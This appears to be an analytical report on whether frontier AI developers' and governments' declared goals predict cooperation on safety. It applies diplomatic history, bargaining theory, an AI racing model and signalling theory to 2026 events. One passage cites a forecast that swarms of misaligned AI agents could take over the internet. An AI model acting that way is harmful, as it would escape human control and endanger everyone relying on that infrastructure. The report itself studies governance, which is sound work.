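# Do AI developers' stated goals predict whether they will cooperate on safety?

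## What is being predicted, and from which statements

Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, tend to state very ambitious goals, such as curing most diseases or building machines more intelligent than any person. Governments that sponsor this work talk about leading the world in it. Some observers infer from the scale of these goals that such actors will refuse any limits on pursuing them, or will break whatever agreements they sign. This inference matters because many proposals for making AI development safer need competitors to restrain themselves together, and few people will put much effort into negotiating with a party they believe will never bargain.

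The events of November 2026 fit this conclusion badly. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, delayed training of the company's next model by at least six weeks. The same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, as Business Standard reported. Eleven days earlier Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose governments compete for supremacy in AI, had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these men had renounced his aims, and Altman wrote, "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

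Developers' large aims may be a poor guide to their conduct, or observers may have drawn the wrong prediction from them. A sceptic would say that developers are sincere about their aims but that their talk of limits commits them to little. Choosing between these explanations requires examining what developers have said and defining what would count as cooperating.

### What the aims are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that governments care about AGI because whoever reaches it first is usually said to gain a crucial strategic advantage. Superintelligence is further off. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) used the word for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", while Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks,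 warns OpenAI*, gives a less demanding definition, machines more intelligent than the smartest humans. In this report, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

Amodei rejects the term "AGI" and writes of "powerful AI" instead, as The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* noted, so a search for executives who say they want AGI would miss him. Since September 2026, the US government has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. An executive order told agencies to adopt the term where the law allows and to propose a definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump's reason is that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore a dialogue about AI, and its name is no evidence that either government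 has set out to build superintelligence in the narrower sense. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

### Four kinds of statement

A *goal* is an outcome that the speaker wants to bring about. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gives OpenAI's goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". This goal includes nothing about rivals or rules. It also differs from a promise, because OpenAI can fail to reach it but cannot break it.

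An *ideology* is a view of how the world should be ordered, especially who should hold power in it. When OpenAI wrote that it wanted "to make sure democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI", it took a side between political systems. Amodei (2026) takes the same side in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An ideology probably affects cooperation mainly through the choice of partners, but it constrains that choice less than these statements suggest. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on AI, to the extent that this is possible.

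A *forecast* is what the speaker expects to happen, whether or not he wants it. In his September essay, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, which he plainly hopes will happen. He also worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Similarly, an executive who says that superintelligence is coming has told his audience what he expects. That alone doesn't show that he wants it, though a denial would be hard to believe if he is spending billions to hasten it.

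A *commitment* is a statement of what the speaker will or will not do. In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's. Anyone can later ask whether the evaluators received that access. According to Amodei, they had started work by November. Some commitments are conditional, meaning they bind only if something else holds, such as rivals doing the same.

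These are hard to tell apart in practice because speakers combine them. In his November essay, Amodei rejects a halt to AI development in a sentence that contains all but one of them. His claim that stopping is "infeasible" is a forecast, and his view that authoritarian states must not get there first is ideology. He also says he believes that developers can build AI safely, and adds in a parenthesis that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", which is a conditional commitment. Readers could therefore quote the same sentence as evidence that Anthropic will never stop or that it would.

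Developers' own labels do not help much in telling goals from commitments. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says, "Our first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity." By the definitions above this is a goal, and one so broad that it would be hard to say when the company had broken it.

Audiences add to the confusion when they attribute goals to a speaker who never declared them. American technologists and officials have long described China as racing to AGI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority and were pursuing economic growth through the adoption of AI. Their account is more than a year old and Beijing's plans may have changed, but anyone who predicts Chinese behaviour from a goal of reaching AGI must first show where Beijing declared that goal. Similarly, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic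 thezvi writes that Anthropic's Amodei "admits" to racing toward superintelligence, when Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. The critic may well have read the company's conduct correctly, but a goal inferred from conduct cannot test whether *declared* goals predict anything.

### A ladder of cooperation

"Cooperation on safety" is as loose a phrase as "goal". It covers very different acts, which we can rank roughly by how much the actor gives up.

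1. *Talking.* The parties exchange views on risks. The White House describes its dialogue with China in about these words.
2. *Sharing information about dangers.* One party warns another of an accident, or explains how it tests its systems. Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.
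3. *Adopting common rules.* The parties hold themselves to the same standards. Six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the participants undertook to meet regularly and work out standards.
4. *Accepting outside checks.* Somebody from outside the developer inspects its work. The September accord asks each company to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, though it appoints no common auditor and fixes no method of testing. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a more intrusive version.
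5. *Accepting limits on one's own development.* The developer trains its systems later, or more slowly, or to a lower level than it could. OpenAI floated such a limit in 2023, when it suggested that the leading projects might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability.

The rungs are only roughly in order, and developers need not take them strictly in sequence. Anthropic's six-week delay belongs at the top of the ladder, yet the company announced it alone, without any common rule on when its rivals may train. Amodei's September plan also has steps, and he says they need not be taken strictly in sequence either, but he sorts them by who has to join in (one company, then the companies of democratic countries, then rival governments).

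An actor may also cooperate on the lower rungs but not the higher ones. At their September summit, Trump agreed with Xi on the incident channel, then told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Trump administration was therefore willing to cooperate with China on the second rung but, in September, not on the fifth. A prediction that "they will not cooperate" is too vague to be wrong unless it specifies a rung. Trump's two positions are consistent, because a hotline does not slow the United States down, so the aim of staying ahead gives little reason to refuse one.

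### Agreeing, keeping and refusing

Companies often sign an agreement years before they have to act on it, and different things may predict whether they sign and whether they comply. A company can sign in good faith, then break the agreement two years later because a competitor is getting ahead. It can also sign because it expects nobody to check whether it complies. Reluctance to sign is ambiguous too, because a company that expects to keep its word has more reason to negotiate the wording than one that does not.

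The inference from large aims conflates two predictions, that developers will refuse any limit and that they will break any agreement. Both can't be true of a given agreement, since a developer can't break an agreement it never signed. They also call for different remedies. Verification, in which one party checks on another, can do something about a signatory who is tempted to cheat, but much less about a party that refuses to negotiate. Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. OpenAI's November proposal has less detail on verification. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it does not say who would check that laboratories respect the limits, or what would happen to one that did not. Yet the proposal itself, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, complains that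 the company makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

The strongest claim about ambitious actors is that they are unconditionally hostile. *Unconditional hostility* means preferring continued conflict or racing to every possible agreement, assuming both sides would keep it. The opposite is *conditional willingness*, which means preferring at least one such agreement to continued conflict or racing.

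This definition is demanding. No number of refusals can prove unconditional hostility, since the actor may have objected only to the terms each time, but one sincere acceptance disproves it. (An actor that signs while planning to cheat has not sincerely accepted, because it prefers an outcome in which only the other side keeps its word.) Agreeing to a hotline is enough, so a government that sincerely wants one is not unconditionally hostile, but we learn almost nothing from this about whether it would ever slow down. We should therefore also specify the level of cooperation, and ask whether there is any agreement to limit its own development that the actor would prefer to racing.

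Trump explained his refusal to share by saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He did not say what he would do without a lead. In his April statement of principles, which also sets out the goal of general AI for as many people as possible, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is conditional willingness close to the top of the ladder, but it is phrased as a forecast, and nobody can hold OpenAI to it. The November essay goes further, saying that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. OpenAI calls this a commitment, but how much it binds the company depends on who decides that control is about to be lost, which the essay does not specify.

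### Who has declared what

Four declared aims, in the words of the actors or their leaders:

| Actor | Declared aim | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" | April 2026 | Altman |
| Anthropic | to "help the world realize AI's extraordinary benefits and greatly reduce the risk" | November 2026 | Amodei |
| US government | "we're leading China by a lot and we're going to keep it that way" | September 2026 | Trump, in CBS News |
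| Chinese government | to "fully unleash the potential of AI while ensuring its safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness" | 2025 | AI Governance Action Plan, in The Wire China |

Only Trump's aim is exclusive as worded, meaning that he can achieve it only if a rival does not. OpenAI's could be achieved with AGI that someone else builds. Brockman once said, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI," a remark that critics of the company quote in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Anthropic's is harder to classify because Amodei thinks his company does more to move others toward safer practice when it leads, so leading serves the aim but is not the aim itself. The Chinese wording comes from a plan that Premier Li Qiang announced at the World AI Conference, where a government risks little by appealing to global solidarity. Xi used similar language with Trump in November,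 saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The actors also include Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and two Chinese firms, DeepSeek and Alibaba. For these companies it is especially important to separate their stated goals from the goals others attribute to them. Das, for example, put Meta and Musk among those "racing to develop superintelligent systems", and mentioned Meta's spending on scientists and its Superintelligence Labs unit. The unit's name is some evidence of Meta's goal, but it does not show on what terms Meta would accept a limit. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke judged that by 2025 DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open models that set the world standard for that kind of system. Neither those releases nor the Chinese government's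 interest in spreading AI through the economy is a statement of either firm's goals.

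## The argument that an ambitious goal means refusal to negotiate

People suspected that some actors would never bargain in good faith long before AI existed. The best versions of this argument are about Napoleon's France and Stalin's Soviet Union, and they are more carefully argued than the versions people now apply to AI developers.

### The revolutionary power

In *Excerpts from A World Restored*, from his study of European diplomacy after Napoleon, Henry Kissinger called an international order legitimate when every major power accepts its framework, including which aims and methods are permissible. States in such an order still disagree over terms, but a *revolutionary power* finds the order itself oppressive and disputes the whole system. It may be acting defensively and may sincerely feel threatened, but "nothing can reassure it" except neutralising its opponents. That would give it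 absolute security, which means absolute insecurity for all the other states. Such a power may still make agreements, but it treats them as manoeuvres to improve its position before the showdown.

Kissinger thought that people used to stability find it hard to believe that a revolutionary power means what it says. They treat its declarations as bargaining positions, look for a grievance that a limited concession would settle, and call anyone who warns them an alarmist. This is a serious reason not to explain away what AI developers say about themselves, since a company that announces it will transform the human condition may mean it.

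George Kennan, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, described the Soviet government in similar terms. In his "long telegram" of 1946, he told Washington that Russia's rulers had learned to seek security in the destruction of rival power, "never in compacts and compromises with it". In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947), an article published under the pseudonym "X", he warned that if Moscow signed a document implying that it shared aims with capitalist states, readers should regard the signature as a tactical manoeuvre.

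Yet Kennan expected a good deal of flexibility from Moscow. He cabled that Soviet power took no unnecessary risks and usually withdrew when it met strong resistance. He predicted that Moscow would stay in the United Nations as long as membership served its purposes. In the article he traced this patience to the ideology itself, since people who think history will destroy capitalism anyway have no reason to hurry. He also advised foreign governments to frame their demands so that Moscow could comply without losing too much prestige, which assumed that it would sometimes comply. He believed that no messianic movement can face frustration forever without adjusting to it. By 1967 he regretted the article's tone, comparing much of it to the primers of "alarmed congressional committees", according to American Foreign Relations' *Containment*. He also claimed to have wanted Europe divided only until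 negotiation became possible.

Part of this reassurance does not carry over to AI. Kennan's Communists could retreat and wait because they thought time was on their side. If an AI developer believes that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a permanent advantage, it is in a hurry and cannot treat a retreat as temporary. In this respect, such a developer might be harder to deal with than the Kremlin, even if it has no revolutionary ideology.

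### Four premises

Applied to AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. The actor sincerely wants what it says it wants.
2. The goal is exclusive, so the actor achieves it only if its rivals do not.
3. The actor prefers pressing on to every agreement it could get.
4. An actor with these preferences will refuse to sign, or will sign and cheat.

The size of a goal does not determine whether rivals can both achieve it. Two companies could work together to cure every disease, but only one can have the best-selling chatbot, even though that is a much smaller ambition. People who infer hostility from an ambitious goal usually assume, without noticing, that rivals cannot share it.

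Kennan would have accepted the first premise, at least in part. He thought that many Soviet leaders believed their own doctrine, but also that they stressed the threat from abroad because it justified dictatorship at home. American AI companies have a similar but milder incentive. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke noted in The Wire China that the companies cite a race with China when they ask for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and relief from state regulation. Speakers may therefore overstate how much they care about beating a rival, but they may also understate it. Kissinger recalled that Hitler justified his claims on the Sudetenland in 1938 by appealing to national self-determination, a principle his opponents accepted, and that this weakened their resistance. An insincere speaker can make such statements as easily as a sincere one. For the sake of argument, though, we can suppose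 that AI developers are sincere, since some are spending enormous sums on what they say they want.

The second premise depends on what people think the technology will do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to beat China to AGI, expected superintelligence to confer "a decisive military advantage" and wrote that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". Both lines appear in *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024), a reply by the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. If Aschenbrenner is right about the advantage, national security becomes an exclusive goal even for a government that doesn't want to dominate anyone. If AI instead spreads through many countries' economies without giving any of them such an advantage, governments can get most of what they want from it even if their rivals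 have it too.

Even an exclusive goal doesn't establish the third premise. Kissinger argued that any power would seek absolute security if it could have everything it wished, so wanting it is quite ordinary. Most powers settle for less because they can't get it without conquest, and a stable settlement, in his view, leaves every party somewhat dissatisfied. He also thought that the terms on offer can help to create a revolutionary power, as the punitive peace after the First World War did in Germany. A revolutionary power therefore differs from others in refusing to accept less than its ideal outcome, and we can't infer that refusal from its description of the ideal.

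### Why some deal should be better than conflict

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave the most influential reason to doubt the third premise. He asked why states ever fight when both sides know in advance that fighting is costly. Both would have been better off accepting the war's eventual settlement without fighting.

He gives the example of two people who may keep $100 if they can agree how to divide it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, suppose that state A would win a war with probability *p*, and that the war would cost the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as fractions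 of what is at stake. Both then prefer peace if A receives a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. A more valuable prize narrows this range, because the costs are smaller relative to the stakes, but it cannot close the range as long as fighting costs something.

Fearon assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling, meaning they like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. He allowed that Hitler may have been an exception. But Robert Powell later argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even when leaders like risk, there are deals both sides prefer to fighting, because fighting destroys something they could have shared.

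Given that a deal exists, Fearon found three ways in which rational parties might still miss it.

One reason rivals may fail to reach a deal is hidden information. If each person in his example is sure of winning, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Talking may not correct their estimates, because both have reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia did about how well the Japanese army could fight. Announcing this would have achieved little, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining the plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work. AI developers face a similar difficulty. A company could show a rival how close it is to superintelligence by revealing its methods, but it might lose its lead by doing so. Outsiders can learn something by testing the models the company releases, but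 they can't learn what it is holding back.

The parties may also be unable to trust each other's promises. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings, which often keep people honest, do not help here because a man who has been shot in the back cannot retaliate. A related problem arises when a state is about to become much stronger. It would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing will hold it to that promise. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately.

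The remaining obstacle is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon thought this rare, because parties can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, take turns, or draw lots, as he says Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is really a problem of trust. Even for an indivisible prize there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, but neither can be sure that the other will honour them. (After drawing lots, for instance, the loser may decide to fight anyway.)

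### Which obstacle applies to superintelligence

The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to advanced AI and concludes that hidden information and, especially, promises that rivals can't trust create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. It gives less weight to indivisibility, the idea that the stakes can't be shared. This seems right, because countries and companies can share the income, medicines and services that AI produces. Although they can't both have supremacy, they might accept an arrangement in which neither has it.

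Trust is a harder problem, because a developer that secretly breaks an agreement and reaches superintelligence first might put itself beyond punishment, as in the gunslingers' situation. The resulting shift in power could also be larger and faster than any in Powell's cases. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first ever makes war certain by itself. He pointed out that even in July 1914 European leaders did not reason that way, and that they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. This is less reassuring about superintelligence, because nobody has any experience of living in peace with it. A developer might also consider a limit on AI too expensive if it had to monitor every rival indefinitely. Similarly, in one of Powell's models, a state may prefer to fight because deterring its opponent forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

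However, the gunslingers' hostility is conditional, since each would gladly accept peace if somebody could guarantee it. From outside, two developers who want a deal but cannot trust each other are hard to tell apart from two who don't want one, because neither pair signs. Inspections could help only the pair that wants a deal.

### A worked illustration

Simple arithmetic can show how much the size of a goal matters. The example is the author's own, and its numbers are hypothetical.

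Suppose that an actor values its goal at *V* and would lose *L* in a catastrophe. If it races, it has a chance *w* of winning, provided there is no catastrophe, and losing the race is worth 0. If it makes an agreement, it gets a share *s* of *V*. The chance of catastrophe is *r* with racing and *r′* with the agreement. Racing is then worth (1 − *r*)*wV* − *rL*, and the agreement is worth (1 − *r′*)*sV* − *r′L*. Rearranging, the actor prefers the agreement when

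(*r* − *r′*)*L* > [(1 − *r*)*w* − (1 − *r′*)*s*]*V*.

The left side is the catastrophic loss that the agreement saves, on average. The right side is how much more of its goal the actor expects to achieve by racing. The results for four kinds of actor, each with *r′* = 0.05, are:

| Actor | *w* | *s* | *r* | It prefers the agreement if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an even race and an even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | always, however large *V* is |
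| Expects to win, but is offered half | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | *L* exceeds 1.1*V* |
| Has an exclusive goal, so sharing is worth nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | *L* exceeds about 2.7*V* |
| Expects to win, is offered half, and thinks racing adds little danger | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.06 | *L* exceeds about 28*V* |

The actor in the first row prefers the agreement whether its goal is a modest profit or the end of all disease. It would achieve no more of its goal by racing than by sharing, and racing is more likely to destroy everything, so a larger goal only gives it more to lose. The size of the goal does matter in the other rows, where a larger *V* requires a larger *L*, but only because the actor expects to win, cannot share, or sees little danger. We should look for those conditions.

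The refusal in the second row also depends on the offer. An actor with an 80 per cent chance of winning has good reason to turn down an even split. But even if *L* is zero, so that catastrophe matters to it only as the loss of the prize, it would accept anything above 67 per cent of the prize. A rival with a 20 per cent chance would accept anything above 17 per cent, so both prefer a range of deals to racing, as in Fearon's example, with the danger of racing in place of the cost of war. If both think they have an 80 per cent chance, however, both want at least 67 per cent, and no split will satisfy them. The negotiations would then fail because at least one of them is overconfident, though an observer might conclude that both were fanatics.

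The illustration leaves out a great deal, including the problem of trust, because it assumes that both sides keep the agreement. Nobody knows the true values of *r* and *r′*. The illustration is useful mainly for showing which quantities to ask about.

### Enmity and ambition

A formal model from before the current AI boom points to the same conclusion. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so it can raise its score by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its level of safety is the probability that the AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

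Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model excludes teams with enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, although these teams most resemble Kissinger's revolutionary power.

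An equilibrium in the model is a level of safety from which no team gains by departing alone. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety slightly, it is more likely to win, which matters more to it the higher its enmity, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These effects balance when safety equals μ/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, the equilibrium is complete safety.

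With two teams and μ = 1, this formula gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster at enmity 1 and zero at enmity 0.5. With five teams, the chances are 80 and 60 per cent. In all these cases the teams want the same transformative machine and value success equally, but the danger varies with how much they mind losing, how many competitors there are, and (through μ) how much they can gain by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of their model.

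Enmity here measures how much worse losing is than winning, as a fraction of how much worse catastrophe is than winning. It need not involve hatred. In the illustration, where winning is worth *V*, losing is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −*L*, enmity equals *V*/(*V* + *L*). An actor with an exclusive goal, in the third row of the table, prefers the agreement only if its enmity is below about 0.27. An actor that badly wants to win can still have low enmity if it fears catastrophe even more.

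The model is limited as evidence about negotiation because its teams choose their precautions separately and can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust, shared research, mergers and agreements could get teams out of the dangerous equilibrium, but they don't model how a team would decide whether to agree. No one has measured the enmity of a real developer, either.

The result about information is more awkward for people who want agreements. When the two teams in the example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent at enmity 1, and from zero to about 42 per cent at enmity 0.5. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has an added reason to cut corners. Verifying an agreement requires disclosure, and inspectors may also discover how far ahead a company is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that secrecy makes trust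 harder to build. Inspectors could publish what they learn about precautions and keep capabilities confidential, though the two may be difficult to separate in practice.

### When refusal is rational

A pessimist can accept all of this but dispute the numbers. An actor may think racing carries less than a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. The actor in the last row of the table puts the risk at 6 per cent, against 5 per cent with an agreement, and refuses an even split unless it considers catastrophe about 28 times as bad as success is good. If it thinks racing adds no danger, and racing has no other drawback, it will insist on a share at least as large as its chance of winning, and so will its rival. Their minimum demands add up to the whole prize, and stopping creates no gain for them to divide.

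An expected lead makes this worse. An actor that is nearly certain of winning will accept only an agreement that leaves it with nearly everything, and its rivals would have to trust it to hand over the rest once it was too strong to compel. So an actor that expects a decisive lead and discounts the danger can rationally refuse an agreement without being fanatical. Trump's position in September looks rather like this, since he claimed a large lead over China and declined to slow down.

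One reply is that racing can be dangerous even if the AI itself never goes wrong. Brakel argues that China and Russia would probably take pre-emptive military action if they expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage, so the actor most confident of winning has to account for the risk of war. He also points out that Aschenbrenner, while urging a race, called the control of much smarter systems an unsolved problem and said that failure "could easily be catastrophic". Someone who believes both claims has a higher *r* than a recommendation to race suggests, unless he is confident of a solution, as Brakel thinks Aschenbrenner is.

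The other reply is that estimates of danger and of one's own lead can change with evidence, while the goal stays the same. An accident or a rival's unexpected success could turn a refusal into an acceptance. But evidence can also reveal that an opponent really is beyond accommodation. Powell's example is the approach of the Second World War. Britain was unsure of Hitler's ambitions for years and kept making concessions. It became more willing to fight as it became more certain, and shortly before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of "accommodating him". Hitler's occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia had persuaded the British, and Kissinger dates the recognition of Hitler's true aims to the same event. Both accounts support the idea that unconditionally hostile actors exist, but in both, Hitler was recognized as one only after he acted.

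### From preferences to conduct

The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because an actor that would rather race than accept any limit on its own development can do more than refuse every agreement or cheat. It can sign and keep an agreement that does not affect the race, such as the incident hotline. It can also accept a limit because its rivals are strong enough to impose one, much as Kennan expected Moscow to withdraw when it met resistance. If an agreement is tactical, in Kissinger's sense, the actor will still keep it while the tactical reasons last, and other parties can sometimes prolong those reasons with inspections and continued pressure.

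The premise also fails in reverse, because cheating does not prove that the cheat wanted conflict all along. A gunslinger who prefers peace may shoot first because he fears the other man will.

Mistaking such an actor for one that will never compromise can do harm. Kennan wrote that every man has the privilege "to prove himself right in the thesis that the world is his enemy", since he will eventually be right if he repeats it often enough and acts on it. He meant the Soviet leaders, but a government that refuses to negotiate because it assumes its rival never will could make the same mistake. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China that American talk of a winner-takes-all race to AGI was already damaging the prospects for international cooperation, at a time when they saw strong interest in it in China.

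## What a statement can reveal about intentions

A developer that would never bargain can issue the same press release as one that would bargain on the right terms. Outsiders have to judge which kind a developer is from what it says and does. Economists and political scientists have worked on this problem since the early Cold War, and most of their answers depend on whether an actor with the opposite intentions would have made the same statement.

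### When cheap talk informs

A statement is *cheap talk* if making it has no downside for the speaker, so that sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, explains why a state usually proves nothing by saying "I am resolved". If opponents made concessions to every state that claimed resolve, every state would claim it, and opponents would learn nothing from the claim. An AI company's assurance that it takes safety seriously has the same weakness.

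Talk can still inform when speaker and listener want partly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver whose response affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver learns more as their preferences become more alike. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired them, so the theorem stands.)

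Rough statements can remain credible when exact ones cannot. In an invented example, a company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the company wants them 0.1 looser. If the regulator believed any figure the company gave, the company would report 0.1 less than the truth. The regulator would learn to add the difference back, the company would lower its figure further, and soon the figures would be meaningless.

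Suppose instead that the company says only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator responds with the middle of the range, 0.85 or 0.35. A company whose model stands at 0.8 would like restrictions of 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it admits the danger. One at 0.6 would like 0.5, and truthfully reports the lower range. If the company wanted restrictions only 0.05 looser, it could credibly distinguish three ranges. If it wanted them 0.25 looser or more, the regulator would learn nothing. (These figures assume that both sides mind an error in proportion to its square.)

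According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if its interests coincide with the receiver's, but its message is no more useful than noise if one party's gain is always the other's loss. Rival AI developers are somewhere between these extremes. Both would suffer if either caused a catastrophe, so each has some reason to believe the other's warning that a training method has produced dangerous behaviour. But they also compete for the lead, so a company might exaggerate the danger to frighten a rival away from a productive method. A claim to be months from superintelligence deserves less belief than such a warning, because the company may gain from making it whether or not it is true.

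### Who is listening

A statement such as "We will build superintelligence first" reaches investors, recruits, regulators and rivals at once. Investors may hear a promise of enormous returns, while engineers choosing an employer hear that the company will have interesting work. A regulator might see a reason for closer oversight or, if he fears foreign competition, for approving a new power station. Rivals are likely to conclude that they can't wait. An executive who needs capital has reason to make the statement even if he would gladly sign an agreement to slow down, so a rival who hears a refusal to negotiate may be misreading a pitch to investors.

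Reassuring statements can reveal little about a company's intentions. While legislators are drafting rules, a company that wants strict rules and one that hopes to weaken them can both say that they welcome regulation. We learn more from statements that an important audience will dislike. Lindsey describes an argument that states suffer when others think them hostile, which gives them a reason not to claim resolve falsely, even in private. Similarly, a chief executive who tells investors that he would stop training a valuable model if inspectors found it dangerous reveals more about his intentions than one who says the same thing at a safety conference.

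The law can also make some false statements risky. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, at one end of a scale and verifiable disclosure, where the speaker can withhold information but not lie, at the other. A company's statements to its shareholders often fall between the two, because it risks a lawsuit if it misstates its revenue. The risk is much smaller if it misstates its goals, because it is difficult to show that a company never wanted to benefit humanity. A stated goal is therefore close to cheap talk, even in a document that lawyers have checked.

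Investors' reactions might make a company's promise to its rivals informative. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that leaders who mean to cooperate can sometimes reveal this by saying so, provided that competing businesses make costly adjustments because they expect cooperation. Suppose an AI company announced a limit on its training and investors immediately cut its valuation. A company that secretly planned to exceed the limit would lose value too, though it might recover the loss later if it gained a lead. How well this works would depend on whether investors believed the announcement enough to act on it.

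A statement's credibility also depends on who delivers it. In Lindsey's model, a government might choose a diplomat who sympathises with the host country because he will refuse to pass on some of the threats his government does not mean, which makes the threats he does deliver more credible. The same reasoning may apply to reassurance. A company's claim that it is keeping to a limit is more credible from an evaluator who would refuse to repeat it if it were false than from the company's own spokesman.

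### Sinking costs and tying hands

A *costly signal* is an act or statement that an insincere actor would lose too much by copying. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. A leader can *sink costs* by spending something he will not get back, as when he mobilises troops. He can also *tie his hands* by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish him for abandoning. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the second idea to Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to ask how the United States could convince others that it would defend distant allies.

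Anthropic's six-week delay in November is an example of sinking costs, because the company gives up those weeks whatever its rivals do. Its embedded evaluators are closer to tying hands. They burden Anthropic relatively little while it keeps its promises, but make it more likely that staff, customers and officials would hear of a breach. However, Anthropic gave up little by delaying if it needed the six weeks for other work before it could train the model, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. The evaluators tie the company's hands only if they are free to report what they find.

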